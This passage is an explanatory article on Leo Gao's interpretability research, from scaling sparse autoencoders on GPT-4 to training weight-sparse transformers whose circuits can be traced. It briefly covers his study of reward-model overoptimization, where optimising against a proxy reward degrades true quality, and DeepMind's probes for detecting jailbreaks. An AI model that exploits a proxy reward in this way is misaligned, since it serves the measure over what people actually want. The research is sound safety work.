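# Leo Gao's move from sparse autoencoders to weight-sparse transformers

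## 2024: Scaling sparse autoencoders to GPT-4

Leo Gao is an alignment researcher at OpenAI who works on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute and how. In July 2020 he, Connor Leahy and Sid Black founded EleutherAI, at first a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in the open. One of its early projects was a training dataset of 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, described in *The Pile* (2021). In June 2024 Gao and eight co-authors published a way of splitting GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million parts that a person might be able to understand. By the time OpenAI published *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), he had grown dissatisfied with that method and turned to another.

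Gao's best-known earlier work at OpenAI concerns training by human feedback. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. The reward model is only a stand-in for people, so too much optimisation against it eventually makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and tracked the gold score while they optimised against a proxy. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ when they picked the best of $n$ answers, and $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ under reinforcement learning. Both curves rise, peak and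 fall. They chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, before testing it up to $n = 60{,}000$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) names the study as its closest empirical antecedent. In his interpretability work, Gao again fits curves to his results and is wary of any measure that stands in for the real goal.

### Why networks are hard to read

The weights of a neural network are numbers learned in training that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. GPT-4 is a transformer, a kind of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its own output to it, so a list $x$ becomes $x + f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the layer's output. Each entry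 in the list is called a residual channel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because studying it takes little compute, has 768 of them.

Interpretability researchers look in these numbers for features, which are properties of the input, such as "inside a quotation", that the network represents internally. The term is loosely defined. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single unit of a layer). They used the third, though they acknowledged that it was slightly circular. They also assumed that each feature corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across many activations, so that a list of activations is a weighted sum of the patterns for the features present.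 Some familiar evidence for this comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

Researchers could interpret a neural network by labelling its neurons if each feature had its own neuron. Some neurons in image models do represent a single feature, but this seems rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

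The leading explanation is a hypothesis called superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network could therefore store far more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also looks like weak activity in its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), such a network compresses a list of features $f$ into a shorter list $x = Wf$ and tries to recover it as $f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}x + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when features were usually active. When each feature was absent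 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

Some arithmetic on that pentagon shows why rarity matters. If the directions have length one and only the first feature is active, reading the five directions back gives 1 for the first, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative $b$ removes the 0.31s. If two features at non-neighbouring corners are active, they partly cancel, so each reads 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. The network then gets the answer badly wrong, but this seldom happens if features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from this, and by 2026 the hypothesis had drawn a direct challenge.

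A list of features would still not explain how the network computes one feature from another. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed that features connect to form circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out one behaviour and that a person can follow. They also proposed that similar features and circuits appear in different models. Researchers usually test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average, and checking whether the output changes.

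### How the autoencoder works

If superposition holds, the features are present in the activations but mixed together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them without labeled examples of each feature. It learns to reconstruct the first network's activations using a very large set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature.

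By early 2024 several groups had trained autoencoders of this kind, mostly small ones on small models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set out to make the method work at the size of GPT-4. Willison noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that the paper appeared a few weeks after Anthropic had announced millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and that two of its authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI within the previous month. Gao, the primary contributor, wrote the training code, ran most of the scaling and architecture experiments and designed one of the quality measures. Gabriel Goh suggested TopK, the rule at the centre of the method.

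The input $x$ is the residual stream at one token, taken five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 or at layer 8 of GPT-2 small's twelve. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix to get one number per latent, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

The decoder then adds up the directions that belong to the surviving latents, each in proportion to its value:

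$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices and the offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ to reduce the squared difference between the original and the copy, $\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$.

In a small example, the residual stream has three channels, and the autoencoder has six latents and $k = 2$. The offset is zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder (as it does at the start of training), and $x = (1.5,\ 2.0,\ -2.5)$.

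| Latent | Direction | Encoder output | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | −0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Latents 2 and 4 remain active. The decoder computes 2.0 × (0, 1, 0) + 2.9 × (0.6, 0, −0.8) = (1.74, 2.0, −2.32). The squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09, compared with a squared length of 12.5 for $x$. Two values and the indices of their latents therefore approximate $x$ with little error. Training would tilt direction 4 slightly to reduce that error. The GPT-4 autoencoder does the same with millions of directions.

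Earlier autoencoders used a ReLU instead of TopK, which in this example would leave latents 1, 2 and 4 active. They encouraged sparsity by adding a penalty to the loss, $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where the $L_1$ norm is the sum of the latents' absolute values. Researchers want to limit $L_0$, the number of latents that are not zero. $L_1$ is easier to optimise, but it penalises the size of the latents as well as their number, so it shrinks them. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and only latents 2 and 4 active, the penalised loss is lowest when they are 1.8 and 2.7 instead of 2.0 and 2.9, and the squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.17. TopK removes this shrinkage and lets the researcher set $L_0$ directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it. On GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity, and the gap grew with the number of latents. The Gated autoencoder,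 an alternative design from Google DeepMind, performed about as well as TopK at 32,768 latents.

A second problem, which gets worse with size, is that many latents stop activating during training. A latent that never makes the top $k$ receives no correction from the reconstruction loss, so it tends to stay dead. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. In Anthropic's largest autoencoder, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. Gao's team found two remedies. The first was to start each latent with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. The second was an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains the dead latents closest to activating (typically 512 of them) to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, $e = x - \hat{x}$. This term has a weight of about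 1/32 in the total loss and adds about 10% to the computation. In the 16-million-latent autoencoder, 7% of latents were dead.

### The scaling laws

The team trained that autoencoder on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. It fitted the scaling laws, formulas that predict error from size, to results from smaller autoencoders. The team reported error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than that guess.

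As a function of computing power, error followed a power law with a floor. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, the fit is

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own. Ten times the compute removes about 18% of the error above the floor. The authors distrusted this comparison, because an autoencoder with more latents has an easier task and so a lower error may not mean better latents. They therefore also trained autoencoders until they stopped improving, and fitted a joint law in the number of latents $n$ and the number active $k$:

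$$L(n,k) = e^{\,-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \log k \,-\, 0.017 \log n \,-\, 0.042 \log k \log n} + e^{\,-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \log k}$$

The numbers are for GPT-4's activations. More latents can reduce the first term. The product $\log k \log n$ has a negative coefficient, so extra latents help more when more of them may be active. Doubling $n$ cuts the first term by about 11% at $k = 32$ and about 14% at $k = 128$. The second term, about 0.20 at $k = 32$, is a floor that adding latents cannot lower. The law holds only while $k$ is small compared with the number of residual channels. The 16-million-latent autoencoder is not on the curve because the team lacked the compute to train it to convergence.

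The floor surprised them, since a large enough autoencoder can in principle copy anything. They guessed that activations contain a range of material, some of it with little structure. To check, they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional random noise, and error fell with an exponent of only −0.04, against about −0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations. This result is consistent with their guess but doesn't prove it. If the guess is right, some of what activations contain is not made of sparse features, at least not of a kind this method can find.

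With $k$ fixed, autoencoders trained on larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. This was a drawback for a method aimed at the largest models.

### Four measures of quality

Low error was not the goal, since an autoencoder with unlimited latents and $k = 1$ could copy every input perfectly, by giving each one its own latent, without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues therefore judged their autoencoders in four other ways, mostly on GPT-2 small.

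Downstream loss measures how much worse the language model predicts text when the autoencoder's copy replaces the real residual stream. TopK's advantage was larger on this measure than on reconstruction error. With the 16-million-latent autoencoder's copy substituted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Earlier papers had instead reported the share of performance recovered compared with setting the activations to zero, and the same autoencoder scores 98.2% on that measure. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any copy scores well by comparison, which makes the compute figure the more accurate guide to how much the autoencoder loses.

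For the probe loss, which Gao designed, the team listed features they expected a good autoencoder to contain and checked whether any single latent tracked them. They assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as the language of a passage from the European Parliament or whether a named person is a journalist. For each task they fitted a simple classifier to every latent in turn and kept the best:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\big]$$

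where $y$ is the right answer, $z_i$ is latent $i$ before TopK and $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. Latents did better than raw residual channels. On GPT-4 the scores improved during training although nothing in the training mentioned the tasks, which is decent evidence that the method finds some real features. It says little about features nobody thought to list.

Explainability measures whether a short description predicts when a latent activates. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the description predicts, and precision is the share of its predictions that are right. Earlier automatic scoring emphasized recall, so the description "the word stop" scored well for a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", although it is far too broad. Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the judge took too much compute, so the team used a lighter tool, Neuron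 to Graph. It cuts each activating text to the shortest ending that still activates the latent, then tries blanking out the remaining tokens to see which ones matter. This produces a set of token patterns with wildcards. One latent's patterns had precision 0.97 and recall 0.56, while another's had precision 0.06 and recall 0.05. On average, latents were easier to describe when there were more of them and fewer were active at once.

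The team also ran GPT-2 small with latent values predicted from the descriptions alone in place of the real ones. In the best case, GPT-2 small then predicted text better than a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token. Most of what the autoencoder had captured remained unexplained, as the ICLR version states.

The last measure was how many of a network's predictions change when one latent is removed, which should be few if the network's computation is sparse. The researchers removed latents one at a time and recorded the change in the score of every possible next token, over 16 positions. They summarised the changes with the squared ratio of the $L_1$ norm to the $L_2$ norm (the ordinary length of a vector), which equals $m$ when $m$ entries change equally and the rest don't change. By this count, a typical latent affected 10–14% of the entries, and a residual channel affected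 60%.

All four measures generally improved with more latents. Raising $k$, the number of active latents, made token-pattern descriptions worse and effects sparser, while probe scores improved up to a point and then declined. Near $k = 512$, close to GPT-2 small's 768 channels, latents became dense and these trends no longer held. No single setting was best, and the measures provided no basis for deciding which of them mattered most.

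Some individual latents were still striking. One in GPT-2 small activated on text inside quotation marks, especially nested ones, and made the model more likely to close them. Holding a profanity latent at negative values made the model swear much less. In GPT-4, Gao and his coauthors found latents for algebraic rings and for a concept across several languages.

### The limits the authors stated

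The paper also describes other limitations. TopK uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, however simple or complicated. All experiments used passages of 64 tokens, which may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. The probe measure was noisy, and Neuron to Graph could capture only very simple patterns. A large fraction of the random activations that Gao and colleagues inspected, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit one clear meaning. They believed that better techniques and greater scale could overcome this.

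OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), said that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might require scaling to billions or trillions of features. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

Another limit is that the autoencoder finds features at a single point in the model, which more scale would not change. It does not show how GPT-4 computes those features from its input or how later layers use them. OpenAI left these questions about circuits for future work, though the paper's list of contributions credits Gao with "some early explorations into circuit sparsity".

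## 2024 to 2025: From sparse activations to sparse weights

To study circuits, Gao set sparse autoencoders aside. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in which nearly every weight is exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace. Gao explained the change in a talk to the ML Perf reading group, and an attendee published notes under the paper's title. The notes are terse and second-hand, though parts of them match the paper and Gao's own posts. They are the source for his objections to transcoders and to the usual way of labelling latents.

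### Gao's objections to the earlier methods

In the attendee's account, Gao started from the problem that autoencoders don't show how a feature in one layer connects to a feature in the next. An attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which contains the neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small), lie between the two. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) had described the same difficulty. A feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity (a bend in its response, like ReLU's at zero), and anyone tracing one feature to a later one has to account for all of them.

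Transcoders are meant to supply the missing step. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Anthropic built a version called the cross-layer transcoder, whose units can contribute to several later layers. Gao objected that the errors compound, because each transcoder is slightly wrong and the next one works from its output. For example, if each of twelve layers passed on 95% of what the next layer needed, and these fractions multiplied, 54% would be left at the end.

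Scaling up the transcoders causes other problems. Raising L0, the number of units active at once, eventually stops the transcoder from being a bottleneck, so it no longer has to separate its input into features. Something similar had happened to the 2024 autoencoders at high $k$. Adding more units makes each one activate less often and represent something narrower, until features split into meaningless fragments. Gao added that some features are naturally sparser than others, so no single setting suits them all.

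Even a good transcoder leaves the connections between features dense. Leaving attention aside, the strength of the connection from unit $j$ of one transcoder to unit $i$ of the next is

$$v_{ij} = e_i \cdot d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction that unit $j$ writes to the residual stream and $e_i$ is the direction that unit $i$ reads. Two directions in a space of 768 channels are almost never exactly perpendicular, so nearly every $v_{ij}$ is nonzero. Two transcoders with 32,768 units each have about a billion such connections. Gao thought this could not be right, since most things in the world have no direct bearing on most others.

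In the 2025 paper, Gao and colleagues made the related criticism that the connections between Anthropic's transcoder features are too noisy for researchers to get a clean circuit without working out a separate one for each prompt. The circuits Samuel Marks and colleagues had built from autoencoder latents had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Gao's team argued that when such methods do produce readable circuits, they do so by abstracting away computations that nobody fully understands. The circuit may then partly reflect the researcher's choice of abstraction.

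Gao also distrusted the usual way of labelling latents. After the talk, an attendee asked why he hated his "top k sampling paper", without identifying the paper further. He gave the example of a latent that responds to dogs on jetskis but has been labelled "dogs". The inputs that activate it most strongly all contain dogs, and it is inactive on some random inputs, so researchers accept the label.

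Suppose that 100 passages out of 10,000 mention dogs, and that a latent activates only on the two where the dog is on a jetski. The label "dogs" covers both activations, so its recall is 100%. It also predicts 98 activations that never happen, so its precision is 2%. A sample of twenty random passages would contain no dogs about 82% of the time, and would then reveal nothing. Superposition makes this worse, because a latent's middling activations may correspond to something else, such as houses or trees, and neither check is likely to include them.

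Gao preferred a demanding test in which researchers replace the latent's value with one computed from the label alone, here whether a dog appears in the text, and check whether the model still performs as well. He proposed the same test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay of December 2025. Researchers can mislabel a neuron in a weight-sparse model in the same way, so this risk is a reason for stricter checking and only indirectly a reason to change method.

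His remaining objection, in an appendix to the 2025 paper, concerns how strongly a latent activates. A latent for quotations might have a value of 0.4 in one passage and 7 in another. Showing that it activates only inside quotations explains when it is on, but a full explanation must also account for the two values or show that the difference between them doesn't matter.

Gao and colleagues tested this in their own models by restricting each node in a circuit to two values, one low and one high, and moving every activation to the nearer one. If the two values are 0 and 2, an activation of 0.7 becomes 0 and one of 1.3 becomes 2. The circuits could often still do their tasks. The results were very noisy, but larger models with the same number of nonzero weights tended to tolerate the change better. Some nodes did not seem reducible to on and off, so the new method eased this problem without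 removing it. One node took three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list.

### Google DeepMind's results

Other researchers were losing confidence in sparse autoencoders in the same period, mainly because the method did poorly on practical tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, then tested the classifiers on different datasets and on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

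The standard tool for this job is a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's activations. It classified almost perfectly, even on the new material. A classifier that used a single autoencoder latent could not fit its training data. One that used about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new material. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction did worse than those trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

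These results are better evidence about usefulness than about whether latents match real features. Smith and colleagues pointed out that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, so a probe could succeed by mixing many concepts even if the autoencoder worked as intended. They found the results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction, and they pointed to parallel studies with similar findings. One of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), found that simple methods did about as well as autoencoders even at spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, where autoencoders had looked promising. DeepMind's team deprioritised fundamental research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool. The team had used them to find formatting quirks in its own data.

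Gao does not mention DeepMind's results in his stated reasons for the move, and his interest in sparse circuits goes back at least to the 2024 paper. In November 2025 he commented on Hacker News that he was still excited about SAEs and transcoders. In his December essay he described Anthropic's circuit tracing, which uses transcoders, as giving up some rigour in order to work on the most capable models of the day. With weight-sparse training, he accepted small models in return for more rigour.

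### Sparse weights as a route to sparse circuits

Gao distinguished three kinds of sparsity in a short post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature activates only occasionally, which a sparse autoencoder enforces. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero, and it produces circuit sparsity automatically if the model's neurons and residual channels are treated as its features. The condition matters because a network with few nonzero weights could still have neurons that people can't interpret.

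Methods other than weight sparsity can produce sparse circuits. Jacobian SAEs, for instance, are autoencoders trained on either side of a layer so that each latent on the output side depends on few latents on the input side. Gao thought such methods might avoid training a new model. He chose weight sparsity because it was a very straightforward way to be sure that no interference weights remained, which are useless connections that exist only because features overlap in superposition. His team had to pretrain a new language model each time, which he called a downside "that we put up with because it makes the circuits really clean".

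A limited supply of weights should also push a model towards features that are easier to read. Suppose that ten neurons all depend on whether the text is inside a quotation. If the model spreads that information over 50 residual channels, the ten neurons need 500 weights to read it. If one channel carries it, they need ten. A dense model has so many weights that it gains little from the second arrangement, whereas a weight-sparse model that uses the extra 490 has fewer left for everything else. The same limit discourages using several neurons for a concept that needs only one. OpenAI said the project's central bet was that a network with many more neurons, each with a few dozen connections instead of thousands, might be simpler to understand.

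The superposition hypothesis gives another reason to expect this. Under that hypothesis, a dense model approximates a much larger, untangled network with few connections, and weight-sparse training is an attempt to learn something like the larger network directly. Gao and colleagues found that residual-stream activations became sparser as they made the weights sparser, but cautioned that sparse weights might not remove superposition completely.

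### How the training works

The models are GPT-2-style transformers, mostly with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, trained to predict the next token of Python code. OpenAI's GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base generated the code. About 10 billion tokens consist of especially simple, repetitive idioms, and another 25 billion are closer to the full range of Python. Gao and colleagues hoped that the simple part would let interesting circuits appear in small models, but they didn't test this.

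At each training step, a standard optimizer, AdamW, adjusts the weights. The training code then keeps the largest-magnitude weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix and applies the same rule to biases and token embeddings. This is much like the TopK rule of the 2024 autoencoder, applied to weights instead of latents.

In the following example each row holds the weights through which one neuron reads four channels, and the rule keeps four weights out of 16. The matrices show the weights before the optimizer's step, after it, and after the rule, with the size of the step exaggerated:

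$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.7 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0 & -0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.1 & 0 \\ -0.4 & 0 & 0.1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.4 & 0 & 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The optimizer updates the zero weights too, so a missing connection can appear if its update is large enough. Here the fourth neuron gains a connection to the first channel, and the third neuron loses its only connection and is now dead. To make dead neurons less likely, the team did not remove a weight if that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four. They later questioned this exception because it made predictions worse and may have kept useless neurons alive.

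Training starts with a fully dense model. L0, here the number of nonzero weights, falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 stays nonzero. Sparser models needed larger optimizer steps, so the team scaled the step size by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, which makes it ten times larger when L0 is a hundred times smaller. Without this adjustment, the gradual decline brought no benefit. The team also found a bug that made the embeddings and biases turn sparse abruptly in the middle of training, but left it in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse.

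The models also have mildly sparse activations. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes or writes back, the model keeps only the quarter of activations with the largest magnitude. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability. The models also include a table of how often one token follows another, which is deliberately dense because its meaning is already clear and the sparse weights then don't need to store the same information.

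Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, which are "sparse" in a different sense. They divide some of their layers into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Most of the weights may go unused for any one token, but nearly all of them are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues count these models as dense. In a weight-sparse transformer, the missing connections are absent for every input. The two kinds of sparsity are compatible, and the team was interested in combining them.

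### The cost

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. This is because of how the chips work, even though almost all of the weights are zero and multiplying by zero contributes nothing.

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of their arithmetic in Tensor Cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A block can be as large as 128 by 256, or 32,768 numbers. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, such a block contains about 33 of them. The chance that it contains none is negligible, so the chip can't skip the block and has to fetch and multiply all 32,768 numbers.

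Gao and colleagues looked for ways around this. The GPU's ordinary cores are slower than its Tensor Cores, but they can handle scattered weights individually, and the team found that they finished sooner when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero. Tensor Cores can also skip zeros if every group of four numbers has at least two, but that at best doubles their speed.

Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. To decide which weights to keep, the training code computes an update for every possible weight and then discards nearly all of them. AdamW also stores running averages for every weight, and the models learned less well when the team pruned those. Starting with a dense model and gradually reducing the number of weights adds more computation. The team did not use its faster routines in training because they would have required a code redesign that slowed research.

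The researchers thought better engineering could solve many of these problems, but not all. Any chip that handles scattered weights needs extra wiring to route each one to the right place, and a dense chip can use that space for arithmetic. They concluded that weight-sparse models can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones. Gao therefore wrote, in his post announcing the paper, that his team was unlikely ever to be able to pretrain frontier models this way. OpenAI saw two ways forward, either extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train models for interpretability.

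## November 2025 onward: The circuits found and the tests of them

A weight-sparse model can still have millions of nonzero weights, too many to read one by one, so Gao and colleagues searched each model for the smallest part, or circuit, that could do one simple task. When Gao announced the results in November 2025, he wrote that the circuits were often "simple enough to draw in their entirety on a whiteboard". By the time Gao and colleagues published the paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, other researchers had begun to test whether such circuits describe what the models actually do.

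### How pruning finds a circuit

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable started as a set or a string.

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention layer, or one residual channel at a point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. In the simplest circuit with a neuron, the neuron reads one residual channel and writes to one, which makes three nodes and two edges.

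To find the circuit for a task, the pruning code gives each node a switch $m_i$ that is either 1 or 0:

$$x_i \mapsto m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the pretraining data. A node that is switched off stays at this average for every token of every prompt, which is called mean ablation. The code trains the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. A small change to the number that controls a switch usually has no effect, so ordinary training can't adjust it. When computing the slope, the code therefore replaces the switch's jump between off and on with a smooth curve.

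The team then chose the number of nodes that brought the task loss to 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They let the pruning code rescale and shift the circuit's final scores to reach this target, though they were unsure whether this was principled in general. They also tuned the pruning settings separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time.

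Their main measure of interpretability was the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across the tasks, which keeps a few large circuits from dominating the result. For three circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary average is 370.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and a dense one that predicted the pretraining data equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. When the researchers ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, the model became much worse at the tasks.

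When the team increased the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models predicted text better and had smaller circuits. Cutting the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Training on more data improved predictions but generally enlarged the circuits. The team had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

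### Two circuits step by step

A small circuit is not necessarily understandable, so the team interpreted three by hand, from two models, spending about a researcher-day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these three are weak evidence of how readable a typical circuit is.

The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does its task almost perfectly. It depends on one attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer. The head compares a number at the current token, called a query, with a number at each earlier token, called a key. It then takes an average of a third number, the value, in which tokens with well-matched keys count most. The circuit works as follows:

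1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the token that opens the string. One, the "quote detector", is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. The attention head, in a later layer, uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value.
3. At the last token, the query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive result favours a double closing mark and a negative result a single one.

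In an example with invented numbers, the query is 2, and the key is 4 at the opening mark and 0 at 19 other tokens. The opening mark's share of attention is $e^{8}/(e^{8}+19)$, or 99.4%. If its value is 3 for a double mark and −3 for a single one, the head outputs about 2.98 or −2.98.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The team was therefore optimistic that someone could work out the circuit from the weights without knowing the task. One of the circuit's nodes kept the same meaning across the whole pretraining dataset, with positive values inside double-quoted strings, negative values inside single-quoted ones and values near zero elsewhere. Gao and his co-authors picked this node as a good example, and other nodes had less clear meanings.

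The bracket-counting circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. In the team's diagram, it has seven nodes and four edges. A value channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head with almost constant attention averages that channel over all the tokens so far. A second head uses the average as its query and activates only if that average is high enough, which makes the model close the list with two brackets.

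An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. The table shows the effect of this, using a made-up threshold of 0.075.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (wrong) |

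Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them. The unpruned model made errors on long nested lists, and these errors tracked the activation that carries the average. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists. This is the best evidence in the paper that a circuit explained something about the model, because the prediction concerned inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. The dense models' errors suggest that they average too, although a different mechanism could cause the same errors.

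This circuit took more tidying than the first. The team removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate, a step they warned can hide superposition. The circuit's channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The team thought the circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task. They were even less certain about the third circuit, in which one attention head appears to copy a variable's name to the place where the program sets its type, and a second head uses the name to look up the type.

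### Reaching dense models

All of these circuits come from models that take too much compute to run in practice. To connect the circuits to ordinary models, the team trained a weight-sparse model together with bridges, which map activations between it and an existing dense model. Each attention and MLP layer has a bridge before it. The bridge's encoder $f_i$ maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and its decoder $g_i$ maps them back.

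Training penalises errors of translation. It also runs hybrids that start in one model, cross a single bridge and finish in the other, and it penalises any difference from the dense model's own predictions. For hybrids that start in the dense model, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{d}\to\mathrm{s}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{\mathrm{d}},\; S_i(f_i(h_i^{\mathrm{d}}))\big)$$

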